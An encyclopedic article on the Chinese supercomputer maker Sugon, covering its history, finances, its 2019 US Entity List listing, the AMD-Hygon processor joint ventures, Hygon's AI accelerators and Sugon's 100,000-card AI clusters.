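# Sugon (Dawning Information Industry): Chinese AI compute and US export controls

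## Sugon and its listing by the United States in June 2019

Sugon is a Chinese manufacturer of supercomputers, servers and data storage. Its legal name is Dawning Information Industry Co., Ltd, and both "Dawning" and "Sugon" come from the Chinese word *shuguang*, meaning "first light". The company grew out of a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organisation. It is also the largest shareholder of Hygon, which designs server processors and accelerators, the parallel chips that run AI models. In June 2019 the United States put Sugon on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send to listed foreign organisations. In July 2026 Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-designed AI accelerators. This makes Sugon a useful test of what export controls on computing power can achieve.

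### From a state laboratory to a listed company

The Dawning machines began under the 863 programme, a fund for high-technology research that the Chinese government set up in March 1986. With its support, a research centre inside the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology finished Dawning 1 in October 1993, under the computer scientist Li Guojie. Dawning 1 was a symmetric multiprocessor, a machine in which several processors share one memory, and ran at about 640 million operations a second.

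Export controls were part of Sugon's history from the start. According to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *Dawning 1 Opens the Road to a Chinese High-Performance Computing Industry* (2014), three days after Dawning 1 was completed, the Western governments' export control committee, CoCom, lifted its embargo on selling China computers capable of a billion operations a second. The article treats the timing as proof that a domestic machine breaks an embargo. But three days is very fast for a committee of governments to act, and CoCom, a Cold War body, shut down the following spring anyway.

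Accounts of Sugon give its founding as either 1996 or 2006, and each date is correct for a different legal entity. The researchers valued the intellectual property in Dawning 1 and used it to attract capital for the first Dawning company, which dates from 1996. Sugon's *Listing Announcement for Convertible Corporate Bonds* (2026) traces the company now traded in Shanghai to Tianjin Shuguang Computer Industry, which the Institute of Computing Technology founded with two corporate partners and two individuals on a capital of 60 million yuan. That company received its business licence on 7 March 2006, became a joint-stock company at the end of 2010 and listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange on 6 November 2014, after selling a quarter of its enlarged share capital at 5.29 yuan a share.

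Many of the machines from these years ran on American chips. The Dawning 4000A, which entered the world's top ten in 2004, used more than 2,500 AMD processors. The designers first planned to use Loongson, a Chinese processor, in its successor, the 5000A. But the customer, the Shanghai Supercomputer Center, wanted Microsoft Windows, which Loongson could not run, so the 5000A used 7,680 AMD chips instead. It ranked tenth in the world in November 2008. Fu (2009), in *The Innovation Path of the Dawning High-Performance Computers*, credits the Dawning project's success to its combination of national strategic goals with commercial ones. Those goals conflicted in the 5000A, because the customer's choice of software ruled out the Chinese processor.

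The Academy still holds the largest block of shares. Its institute owns an asset manager, Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, which held 14.68 per cent of Sugon in March 2026, about five times the stake of the next shareholder, Li Jun, who heads the company. Sugon's *Prospectus for the Initial Public Offering* (2014) named Zhongke Suanyuan as the controlling shareholder. Sugon dropped that description in April 2026, when its *Notice on the Change of Controlling Shareholder and Actual Controller* (2026) stated that no single holder could any longer decide shareholder votes or pick most of the board. This change in legal status followed a decline in Zhongke Suanyuan's stake, but it was hardly a break with the Academy, since no shares changed hands with the notice and the directors and managers stayed in place.

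### What Sugon sells and earns

Sugon mainly sells high-end computers, from rack servers to complete supercomputers. It also sells storage systems, network security products, cloud platforms for local governments and companies, and data centres with liquid cooling, and it rents out computing power from a network of AI computing centres. Sugon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of 14.96 billion yuan (very roughly two billion dollars), of which 12.5 billion came from equipment. Software, systems integration and technical services brought in 2.4 billion, 75 per cent more than the year before. Their gross margin was 47 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for equipment.

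Sugon also reported sales outside China of 3.2 million yuan, or about 0.02 per cent of revenue, so it has almost no foreign market to lose under sanctions. Five customers accounted for 82.6 per cent of sales. One of them, new in 2025, accounted for 19.4 per cent, and Sugon identifies it only as "Customer 1".

Sugon's growth was slow until recently and then very fast. The 2026 results come from Wallstreetcn's *Sugon: Net Profit for the First Three Quarters 1.725 Billion Yuan* (2026), which summarizes the company's third-quarter filing.

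| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on year | Net profit (million yuan) | Change on year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 14.35 | | 1,836 | |
| 2024 | 13.15 | −8% | 1,911 | +4% |
| 2025 | 14.96 | +14% | 2,176 | +14% |
| January to September 2026 | 12.24 | +39% | 1,725 | +79% |
| July to September 2026 | 4.77 | +61% | 753 | +217% |

Sugon's quarterly profit tripled from 237 million yuan in a weak quarter of 2025. The company attributes the growth to Chinese demand for computing power, which raised its sales of high-end computers and accompanying software. That seems broadly right, but JRJ's *Sugon's Third-Quarter Revenue Up 60.68%* (2026) calculates that investment income, nearly all of it from associated companies such as Hygon, made up 36.6 per cent of pre-tax profit over the first nine months of 2026. The balance shifted towards Sugon's own business in the third quarter.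 Orient Securities, a broker that JRJ cites, put operating profit without such income at 575 million yuan for the quarter, more than 23 times the figure a year earlier. Inventories also more than doubled over the nine months, rising by 4.5 billion yuan, and another broker lists possible write-downs on them as a risk.

In July 2026 Sugon raised 8 billion yuan, more than three and a half times its 2025 profit, by issuing convertible bonds to fund its expansion. According to the bond announcement, 3.5 billion is for AI computing clusters, about 2.5 billion for machines to train and run AI models, and 2 billion for storage built from Chinese parts.

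### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. To add an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it takes part in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Anyone who then wants to supply the organisation with items subject to the EAR must follow the licence requirement in its entry, whether the items are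 exported from the United States, re-exported from a third country or transferred within China. Broadly, the EAR cover items located in the United States or of American origin, foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American content (25 per cent for China) and certain foreign products that depend directly on American technology. A Korean or Taiwanese supplier whose product fell outside all of these categories could keep selling to a listed firm without a US licence.

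### The rule of 24 June 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its case in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), which took effect on 24 June 2019, three days after the Commerce Department made it public. BIS first identified the National University of Defense Technology, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and Sugon as the leaders of Chinese work on exascale supercomputers, which can do at least 10^18 calculations a second. O'Keeffe (2019), in *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, explained that supercomputers are of military interest because countries use them to develop nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence.

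BIS had already listed the university in February 2015 for using American processors and boards in supercomputers that BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. BIS wrote that the university had since continued buying under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, and from four addresses that were not in its entry. The 2019 rule added the alias and addresses to the entry. When BIS listed Sugon, it had therefore already seen a Chinese supercomputer builder continue buying after being listed.

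BIS gave evidence of very different strength for the two new members of the trio. It said that the Wuxi institute is owned by a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff and has a mission to support military modernisation. It wrote only one sentence about Sugon, stating that the company "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers.

BIS listed the Hygon companies because of their ownership, without accusing them of any act of their own. It described Sugon as the majority owner of the parent company, which in turn held stakes in two Chengdu firms, one that designs x86 chips (the type that Intel and AMD make, on which most server software runs) and one that works on chip production. The committee concluded that all three posed a "significant risk" of becoming involved in activities against US interests. The rule spells the parent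 "Higon" and gives "Hygon" as an alias of the Chengdu design firm. Listing these companies also affected AMD, which had licensed processor technology to a Chinese joint venture in 2016. The five additions did not include the Institute of Computing Technology, which controlled Sugon at the time.

The same terms applied to all five. Suppliers needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary components, and could not use the licence exceptions that normally let some shipments go without one. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve. (A "policy of denial" is stricter.) Goods already on their way to a port on 24 June under an existing order could still go through.

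BIS acted against supercomputing for the military, and the rule does not use the term "artificial intelligence". It still affected a future builder of AI clusters because Sugon made both kinds of machine, with chips from the same supplier.

### Military customers, replies and the exascale machine

It is plausible that a supercomputer maker with Sugon's origins in state research has military customers, but readers can't check the details of BIS's claim against public evidence. BIS named no customer, contract or date, and it did not cite the statements in which Sugon supposedly acknowledged such customers. The Defense Department later put Sugon on its own lists of companies with Chinese military links, in 2020 and again in 2022, which added a second agency's judgement but no document that outsiders could check. Sugon's annual report for 2025 mentions oil, electricity, weather forecasting and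 animation as typical uses of its high-performance computers, and no military ones. That is weak evidence against the claim, because a company under sanctions has every reason to leave military customers out, and the report withholds the names of even its largest new buyers.

The Commerce Department listed Sugon a month after blacklisting the telecoms company Huawei, and a week before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Japan to restart trade talks. The listing could therefore be read as a bargaining chip. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute who informally advised the administration, took the opposite view in the *Los Angeles Times* in June 2019. He welcomed the listing as a sign that Washington would not trade advanced technology for Chinese purchases of commodities. The rule does not settle which reading is right, but the national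 security case did not depend on the summit, because the university had been listed since 2015.

China's embassy in Washington did not immediately answer the newspaper's request for comment, and the article includes no reply from Sugon. AMD said it would comply and was reviewing the order's effect on its joint ventures. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, had already said at a conference in Taiwan that the company would not license its newer technologies to Chinese firms. Anand Srinivasan, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said Sugon was "going to be pinched". He thought the business was profitable for AMD but too small to matter. O'Keeffe noted that Intel and Nvidia also sold to Sugon, so the listing threatened more than the partnership with AMD.

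It is less clear what became of Sugon's exascale machine. The company had a prototype by 2018, built with Hygon processors and accelerators. In 2021 supercomputing specialists outside China reported that two Chinese exascale systems were running, one from the university and one from the Wuxi group's Sunway line, but none from Sugon. The listing may well explain this, by disrupting the supply of the chips in the design, but that is an inference from the timing. By 2026 Sugon was presenting itself to bond investors mainly as a builder of AI clusters, and its announcement to them lists no exascale supercomputer among its achievements. Some of those clusters may well pass 10^18 operations a second, but AI work mostly uses low-precision numbers, which chips process far faster than the 64-bit numbers traditionally used to measure exascale performance.

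## Hygon: processors licensed from AMD and accelerators for AI

Sugon buys both server processors and AI accelerators from Hygon. The processors began as an American design that AMD licensed in 2016 to its joint ventures with Hygon. The origin of the accelerators is less clear. Hygon has grown very fast by selling both. Its *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) gives revenue of 14.4 billion yuan, 57 per cent more than in 2024. DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* reports revenue growth of 66.5 per cent for the first half of 2026.

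### The two joint ventures of 2016

AMD needed money when it made the licensing deal. When Lisa Su took over in October 2014, some analysts expected the company to go bankrupt, as O'Keeffe and Spegele (2019) reported in *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'*. Three weeks later she met officials at the industry ministry in Beijing. In February 2016 AMD agreed to license processor technology to Hygon, then called Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC) and backed by Sugon, for $293 million plus royalties.

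The partners set up two companies in Chengdu. AMD held 51 per cent of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and 30 per cent of Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, and Hygon held the rest of each, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. Cutress and Wilson (2020) write in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* that AMD also owned at least 51 per cent of Hygon itself. That is probably a mistake, since it would have given AMD control of both ventures, and the US government named Sugon as Hygon's majority owner.

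Cutress and Wilson describe how a chip moved between the two companies. HMC held AMD's core design. It sent the design firm a floorplan, which shows where the parts sit on the chip, but not the register transfer level (RTL), the detailed description of the logic that works rather like source code. The design firm asked for changes, and AMD engineers at HMC accepted or refused them. The design firm then ordered chips from HMC, which had the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries make the silicon. The design firm bought the silicon from HMC, packaged it in China and sold the finished processors to customers such as Sugon.

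This split let AMD control the company that handled its intellectual property, while the Chinese side controlled the company that sold the product and could therefore call the processor Chinese. Current and former US security officials told O'Keeffe and Spegele that they believed the structure was also meant to sidestep regulation. AMD answered that it had chosen the structure for business and technological reasons, and to comply with the rules. It's hard to tell from the structure alone which account is right, because a deal designed to comply with a rule can look identical to one designed to stay just outside it.

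The licence covered only one core design, the first generation of Zen, which AMD used in its own Ryzen 1000 desktop chips and first EPYC server chips. It didn't extend to Zen 2, and AMD told Tom's Hardware that it had not transferred the RTL to the joint venture. AMD also removed parts that would have required an export licence, such as its encryption technology.

### The Dhyana processor

The result was Dhyana, which reached the Chinese market in 2018. The basic version had eight cores on one piece of silicon, and the server version combined four of these for 32 cores. Cutress and Wilson tested both after a US subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon closed and its engineering samples came up for sale.

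Testers found that Hygon's version had the same core layout and cache sizes as Zen, and nearly the same speed on whole-number arithmetic. But Hygon had replaced the standard encryption functions with Chinese ones (SM2, SM3 and SM4), and many simple instructions ran at half the rate, with one addition per clock cycle instead of two. The eight-core chip performed between AMD's six-core and eight-core Ryzen desktop processors of the same generation. A server with two 32-core chips often performed worse than a single eight-core Ryzen, but that result is a poor measure of the chip because the testers could use only half its memory channels and could not get its vector instructions to work.

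Cutress and Wilson think AMD slowed Dhyana deliberately so that it could export the design. AMD would not discuss the changes, so this remains a guess, but it fits AMD's public position that the technology was less powerful than other processors already on sale.

### The dispute in Washington

Shortly before AMD announced the deal, Defense Department officials were alarmed to learn that the partners had given a presentation in China about making the country a leader in processors. They pressed AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investments on security grounds. AMD refused, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over this type of joint venture, and the Treasury agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department told AMD in a letter that it suspected a breach of export controls. The Defense Department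 eventually took the rare step of filing the case with CFIUS without either company's cooperation. The case was still unresolved when Commerce listed Sugon and Hygon in June 2019.

The officials worried mainly that the deal would teach China to make x86 processors. Robert Spalding, a retired general who had worked on the National Security Council, called the technology "the keys to the kingdom". O'Keeffe and Spegele also found that the venture's American managers told staff that Dhyana was for commercial customers such as Baidu and Tencent, while Sugon told state media that x86 technology could serve China's exascale supercomputer. As late as December 2016, Sugon's website described contributing to national defence and security as the company's "fundamental mission". That statement is more concrete than anything the US government cited in its listing, though it doesn't identify a military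 customer.

AMD replied on the day the investigation appeared, and Tom's Hardware reprinted the statement in full in *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. Harry Wolin, AMD's general counsel, wrote that the company had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 and heard no objection to the ventures or the transfer. He added that Commerce had told AMD beforehand that the technology was unrestricted, and that AMD had put in protections against reverse engineering. The Wall Street Journal told Fortune (2019) that it stood by its reporting. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Wolin's denial covers objections to forming the ventures and transferring the technology, and Commerce could have cleared the technology in advance and become suspicious a year later.

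TechNode (2019) criticized the investigation on different grounds, arguing that Chinese companies were passing off imports as a domestic breakthrough and that the deal did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips. This was a fair description of Dhyana, a lightly modified AMD design made by a foreign company, but it looks much weaker as a forecast given what Hygon has sold since.

### What the listing cut off

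The listing ended AMD's technical help and any prospect of a newer licence. It also restricted HMC's orders from GlobalFoundries, so Hygon could still use the design but had no obvious way to manufacture it. Sugon said on WeChat that it had obeyed US law and that the decision would severely disrupt its work with American partners.

AMD lost relatively little. Tom's Hardware gives licensing income of $88 million for 2016, $52 million for 2017, $86 million for 2018 and $60 million for the first quarter of 2019, which adds up to nearly the whole fee. But the accounts in AMD (2020) show no licensing gain in any quarter of 2018. Without 2018, the total is $200 million, roughly what Cutress and Wilson say AMD received. The accounts also show no gain after March 2019, so the listing may have cost AMD about $93 million in fees, plus royalties.

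Hygon kept developing the processors without AMD after the listing, although Cutress and Wilson wrote in 2020 that the listing had in effect killed the project. The company raised more than 10 billion yuan when it floated in Shanghai in August 2022, and by the end of 2025 it was selling its fourth generation of processors. Both Chengdu companies still appear in Hygon's report for 2025 as part of the group.

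Ubergizmo's *Hygon Reveals 512-Thread CPU And AI GPU* (2026) describes the fifth generation, the C86-5G, which Hygon announced in June 2026 and says is already in mass production. The largest model has 128 cores, four times as many as the largest Dhyana. Each core runs four threads (streams of instructions), compared with two on a first-generation Zen core. Hygon claims a gain of over 15 per cent in work per clock cycle, and has added AVX-512, a set of wide vector instructions that the first Zen lacked.

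Changes this deep suggest that Hygon's engineers can now redesign the core itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only ever saw floorplans. They may have gained access to more of the design through HMC, or rebuilt much of it over the following years. Hygon has the money for such work. Its *First Quarter Report 2026* (2026) shows research spending of 1.2 billion yuan in three months, or 30 per cent of revenue. But the specifications come from Hygon, and a test like Cutress and Wilson's would be needed to show how much of Zen remains and how fast the new chip is.

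### The DCU and its software

Hygon calls its accelerators DCUs, for "deep computing unit" or, in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), "Deep-learning Computing Unit". A DCU works like a graphics processor (GPU) used for general computing. The main processor sends it large blocks of repetitive arithmetic, which the DCU spreads over thousands of threads running at once. Hygon began designing the first one in 2018 and had its third generation on the market by the end of 2025.

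Software matters as much as speed because programmers have written most AI and scientific code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Hygon provides the DCU Toolkit (DTK), a package of compilers and libraries that supports HIP, AMD's CUDA-like interface for programming its GPUs. In both CUDA and HIP, the programmer writes a kernel, a small function that every thread runs on its own piece of the data, and launches it over a grid of thread blocks. C or C++ code can therefore often move from CUDA to HIP with modest changes, and DTK then compiles it for the DCU.

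DCUs resemble AMD's GPUs in hardware too. Both run threads in groups of 64, while Nvidia's GPUs use groups of 32. This hints at a common origin, but the published accounts of the 2016 licence describe only a processor, so they don't explain where the DCU's design came from.

Two 2026 papers give specifications for DCUs that their authors used. The JuZhou Team's *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* covers the K100 AI. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations*, by Fan, He and colleagues, compares the BW1000 with Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017. The table gives peak speeds in teraFLOPS (10^12 operations a second), and a dash means the paper has no figure.

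| | K100 AI | BW1000 | Nvidia V100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 64 GB | 64 GB HBM2e | 32 GB HBM2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 896 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Peak speed, 64-bit (FP64) | – | 30 | 7 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (FP16/BF16) | 196 | – | – |

The 196 and the 30 don't make the K100 AI the faster chip, because they measure speed at different precisions.

The supply chain for Hygon's later chips is much harder to trace than Dhyana's. GlobalFoundries made Dhyana, but neither paper names the manufacturer of Hygon's DCUs, and Ubergizmo names none for the 2026 chips. The BW1000 uses HBM2e, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that came mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The memory is plausibly Korean, but no public source shows who made it or when Hygon bought it.

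The K100 AI may not use high-bandwidth memory at all. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* lists its memory as HBM3, but a single stack of HBM3 can deliver around 800 GB/s, and 64 GB would take at least three stacks. The card's bandwidth should therefore be well over twice the 896 GB/s in the table, a figure that fits ordinary graphics memory much better. If the HBM3 label is an error, Hygon could build this card without high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component in China.

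Access to DCUs is also spreading beyond Sugon's customers. In August 2026 the cloud provider UCloud put servers with Hygon's Tianxi accelerators on its public platform, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026). Neither company disclosed how many.

### Training an image model on 224 accelerators

JuZhou 1.0 is a text-to-image model that takes Chinese prompts and runs on a phone. Its developers did the main training on 56 Sugon servers, each with four K100 AI cards. The 224 cards had a combined peak of about 44 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The developers used 40 of the servers for a final training stage that cut the number of steps needed to make an image from 28 to four.

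Getting the training to run took substantial work with Sugon's engineers. The team started with Sugon's ready-made version of PyTorch, the standard AI programming library, and had to upgrade it before current image-model software would run. Some operations then gave slightly wrong numbers, and others had no working backward pass, the step that calculates how to adjust the model after each error. The engineers patched these operations one by one, checked the calculation end to end, and tuned the slowest parts for the K100 AI.

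Communication was the next bottleneck. In this kind of training, every card holds a copy of the model and works on different images, and the cards must combine their adjustments before continuing. The team relied on InfiniBand, a fast network that moves data between servers using little processor time. It also calculated text and image features in advance so that the cards didn't have to repeat the work.

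JuZhou scored 0.70 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, a well-known and much larger model. This is good evidence that a few hundred K100 AI cards can train a working model. It's weaker evidence about large-scale training, because JuZhou has under 0.4 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The developers' claim of "No NVIDIA Dependence" is also somewhat overstated. It covers training and distillation, but the team evaluated the model on Nvidia V100s. The nine million training images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a Western model. Sugon's servers also use InfiniBand modules, and Nvidia is the leading supplier of InfiniBand equipment, although the report doesn't name the modules' maker.

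### A plasma simulation on the BW1000

Fan and colleagues, most of them at the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, moved FBPIC, a program that simulates a laser pulse driving a wave through plasma, to the BW1000. The program repeatedly calculates how fields push particles and how the particles change the fields. HIP compatibility was not enough to run it, because its GPU code was written in Python and compiled with Numba, which no longer maintains support for AMD-style accelerators. The team had to rewrite the main kernels in the C/C++ that CUDA and HIP share.

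The rewritten program gave almost exactly the same physical results on both chips. Adjusting the size and shape of the thread blocks for the DCU then cut the time per simulation step from 149 to 113 milliseconds. The researchers also timed the rewritten program on a V100 and a BW1000 at three problem sizes.

| Problem size (grid points) | V100, ms per step | BW1000, ms per step | BW1000 advantage |
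| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2452 × 512 | 164 | 112 | 1.46 times |
| 1226 × 512 | 109 | 90 | 1.21 times |
| 1226 × 256 | 52 | 50 | 1.04 times |

The BW1000 has more than four times the V100's rated 64-bit speed and twice its rated memory bandwidth, so these gains over a nine-year-old GPU are modest. Fan and colleagues caution against reading the times as a comparison of the two architectures. One program isn't enough for that comparison, and this one spends much of its time on irregular memory access, which peak speeds don't capture. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any estimate of Chinese computing power that simply multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed.

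Adding accelerators sped up the work within one server, but adding a second server brought little or no gain. With a fixed problem, a step took 177 milliseconds on one BW1000 and 94 on four in the same server. On eight, spread over two servers, it took 188, longer than on a single card. When the problem grew with the number of cards, four did 2.72 times the work of one, and eight did only 2.84 times. The measurements can't show how much of the loss came from slow data transfer and how much from cards waiting for each other. The way FBPIC divides its work also contributed, since each extra card adds another boundary across which data must pass. So the result doesn't show that Sugon's network is poor in general.

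### Sugon's stake in Hygon and the failed merger

In June 2025, *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal* (zhangxinyue, 2025) described close ties between Sugon and Hygon. Sugon then held 27.96 per cent of Hygon. Hygon's chief executive, Sha Chaoqun, was a longtime Sugon executive, and Li Jun of Sugon sat on Hygon's board. Hygon's largest customer bought 40 per cent of its output in 2024, for about 3.7 billion yuan. Hygon didn't name this customer but disclosed that the two had ownership ties, which points strongly to Sugon.

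In its 2019 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called Sugon the "majority owner" of Hygon, but Sugon's 27.96 per cent stake is far from a majority. Hygon's flotation in 2022 explains only a little of the difference. The new shares made up roughly 13 per cent of the enlarged company, so Sugon would have held about 32 per cent beforehand if it neither bought nor sold shares. The bureau may have meant "largest shareholder", or Sugon may have had a bigger stake in 2019 that shrank as other investors came in. The legal effect is the same either way, because Hygon has its own entry on the Entity List.

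Sugon counts its share of Hygon's profit as investment income, which came to about 540 million yuan in 2024, when Sugon's net profit was 1.9 billion. The same share of Hygon's 2025 profit of 2.5 billion yuan would be about 710 million, or a third of what Sugon earned that year. Sugon receives cash from its stake only when Hygon pays dividends or Sugon sells shares.

In May 2025 the companies announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon, its largest shareholder. Under terms published in June, Sugon's owners would receive 0.5525 Hygon shares for each Sugon share. This valued Sugon at 116 billion yuan, 28 per cent above its market value of 90.5 billion. Shine's *Hygon to acquire Sugon in US$16.2b share swap* put Sugon's stake in Hygon alone at 88.5 billion. Investors were therefore paying almost nothing for Sugon's own computer-building business.

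Supporters expected the merger to cut duplicated research and overheads and to put chips, servers and software under one management. Critics worried that rival server makers would not want to buy chips from a competitor. That risk seems real but limited, because so much of Hygon's output already went to Sugon.

Hygon dropped the plan on 10 December 2025. Caixin's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025) reports that the company cited major changes in market conditions and the complexity of the deal. The first reason is believable, since Hygon's shares had traded between 126 and 278 yuan over the previous year, and swings that large make it hard to keep a fixed exchange ratio fair to both sides. Hygon said it would continue working with Sugon. Sugon was still booking income from Hygon as an associated company in 2026, so it evidently kept a substantial stake, though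 not necessarily the same 27.96 per cent.

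## How Sugon builds clusters of up to 100,000 accelerators

Sugon builds its largest AI machines out of racks that hold 640 accelerator cards each. Sixteen racks make a cluster of about 10,000 cards, and in July 2026 Sugon opened a machine with 100,000. Cards working on the same job have to exchange data constantly, which gets harder as their number grows. Hygon designs the chips, so much of Sugon's engineering goes into cooling, storage and the links between cards.

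### The card

The 100,000-card machine, the Sugon 8000, uses Hygon's BW1000. Fan and colleagues ran their plasma simulation on the machine and reported the card's 64-bit speed, but not its 16-bit speed, which matters more for AI. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on AI models of the forces between atoms, probably gives the BW1000's 16-bit speed. It used a machine called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), whose accelerators have the same memory size and bandwidth as the BW1000. Their peak speeds are 32.7 teraFLOPS at 64-bit precision (FP64) and 470 at 16-bit (FP16).

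The description of CNIS doesn't name a manufacturer, so the match is an inference, though a fairly strong one. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on simulating fusion reactors, gives the same memory and FP64 figures for "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer", and its software used HIP, which Hygon's cards support. Both papers describe an "InfiniBand-like" network, and Sugon uses the same phrase for its own. But both papers describe servers with eight cards, while Fan and colleagues used four per server and reported a slightly lower FP64 speed for the BW1000, 30 teraFLOPS. The cards may be variants of one design.

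### 640 cards in a rack

In an ordinary AI server, around eight cards exchange data directly. Data for a card in another server has to cross a network, which adds delay, as a Lenovo manager explained in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The delay especially slows mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks, often on different cards.

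To build clusters of this size, Sugon uses the scaleX640, which it launched in November 2025. It is a supernode, a group of accelerators linked so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. According to Soochow Securities (2026), in *Supernode Series Report 2*, the computing boards stand at right angles to the switch boards and plug straight into them, which avoids the signal loss of a conventional backplane (the large circuit board that normally connects them). Li (2025), in *Sugon Launches the World's First Single-Rack 640-Card Supernode*, reported Sugon's claim that very large mixture-of-experts models train and run 30 to 40 per cent faster than on "traditional" systems. The gain is hard to judge without knowing which systems Sugon meant.

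Cards packed this densely produce far more heat than air can easily remove. Sugon therefore immerses the boards in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. The liquid boils on the hot chips, the vapour carries the heat to a condenser, and the liquid flows back. One condensing unit serves two racks, so the basic building block is a pair of racks with 1,280 cards. Architects' Tech Alliance's blog post *Inside scaleX640* puts the unit's cooling capacity at 1.72 megawatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each card and its share of the processors and switches. Sugon claims a power usage effectiveness of 1.04, meaning that cooling and other overheads add 4 per cent to the electricity the computers use.

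### The 10,000-card cluster

In December 2025 Sugon showed 16 of these racks working together as the scaleX cluster. Li (2025), in *Chinese 10,000-Card Supercluster Shown as a Real Machine*, reported that it has 10,240 cards and a total performance of more than 5 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second), but did not state the numerical precision. That works out to about 488 teraFLOPS a card.

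The figures for a single rack seem to contradict this. Soochow Securities gives more than 600 petaFLOPS (thousands of teraFLOPS) per rack. Another reported figure is 630, which would mean 984 teraFLOPS per card, twice the figure for the cluster. A difference in numerical precision could explain the doubling, since many chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But the published memory bandwidth, which doesn't depend on precision, is also doubled.

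| Figure published for one rack | Per card, if it covers 640 cards | Per card, if it covers 1,280 cards | CNIS card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 600 petaFLOPS | 938 teraFLOPS | 469 teraFLOPS | 470 teraFLOPS (FP16) |
| Over 2.3 PB/s of memory bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

A switch to 8-bit numbers can't have doubled the memory bandwidth, because bandwidth doesn't depend on precision. Both figures make sense if they describe the pair of racks that shares a condensing unit. The cluster total then fits too, because eight pairs at 630 petaFLOPS make 5.04 exaFLOPS. The rack figures probably don't describe a faster card, although Sugon says the rack accepts several brands, because 16 racks of that card would have made 10 exaFLOPS. Most likely, someone copied the figures for two racks as the figures for one, and a card delivers between 470 and 490 teraFLOPS at 16-bit precision.

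It is also unclear how far the 640 cards act as one machine. *China's AI compute* (Tao, 2026) defines a supernode as several servers that share memory addresses and work as a single computer. In CNIS, which may use the same racks, chip-to-chip links connect the eight cards in each server, and a network connects the servers at 1,600 gigabits a second per server, or 25 gigabytes a second per card. Soochow Securities' total for links between cards, 570 terabytes a second, would give each of 1,280 cards about 445 gigabytes a second. If the faster links stop at eight cards, a scaleX640 is closer to 80 conventional servers in a very small space than to one computer. This would also fit the results of Fan and colleagues, whose program sped up inside one server but stalled across two.

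### The network and the storage

Sugon says communication takes up 30 to 50 per cent of the time in large training runs. It used to rely on other companies' InfiniBand technology for this, and the scaleX640 still used InfiniBand at its launch. Sugon has since designed its own switches and network cards, called scaleFabric. Like InfiniBand, scaleFabric uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data straight from one server's memory to another's. Each port carries 400 gigabits a second. Soochow Securities puts the delay at about 0.9 microseconds for the network card and 0.26 microseconds for a switch.

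The number of ports on a switch limits how large the network can grow. A scaleFabric switch has 80 ports at full speed. In the usual design, every switch below the top layer uses half its ports to connect down towards the servers and half to connect up. Two layers can then serve 80²/2 = 3,200 server ports, and three layers 80³/4 = 128,000. CNIS has three layers and provides four ports for every eight cards. At that ratio, 100,000 cards need 50,000 ports, less than half of what three layers can serve. Sugon's claim that scaleFabric can connect more than 100,000 cards is therefore credible based on port counts, although these don't show how well the network performs when every card sends data at once.

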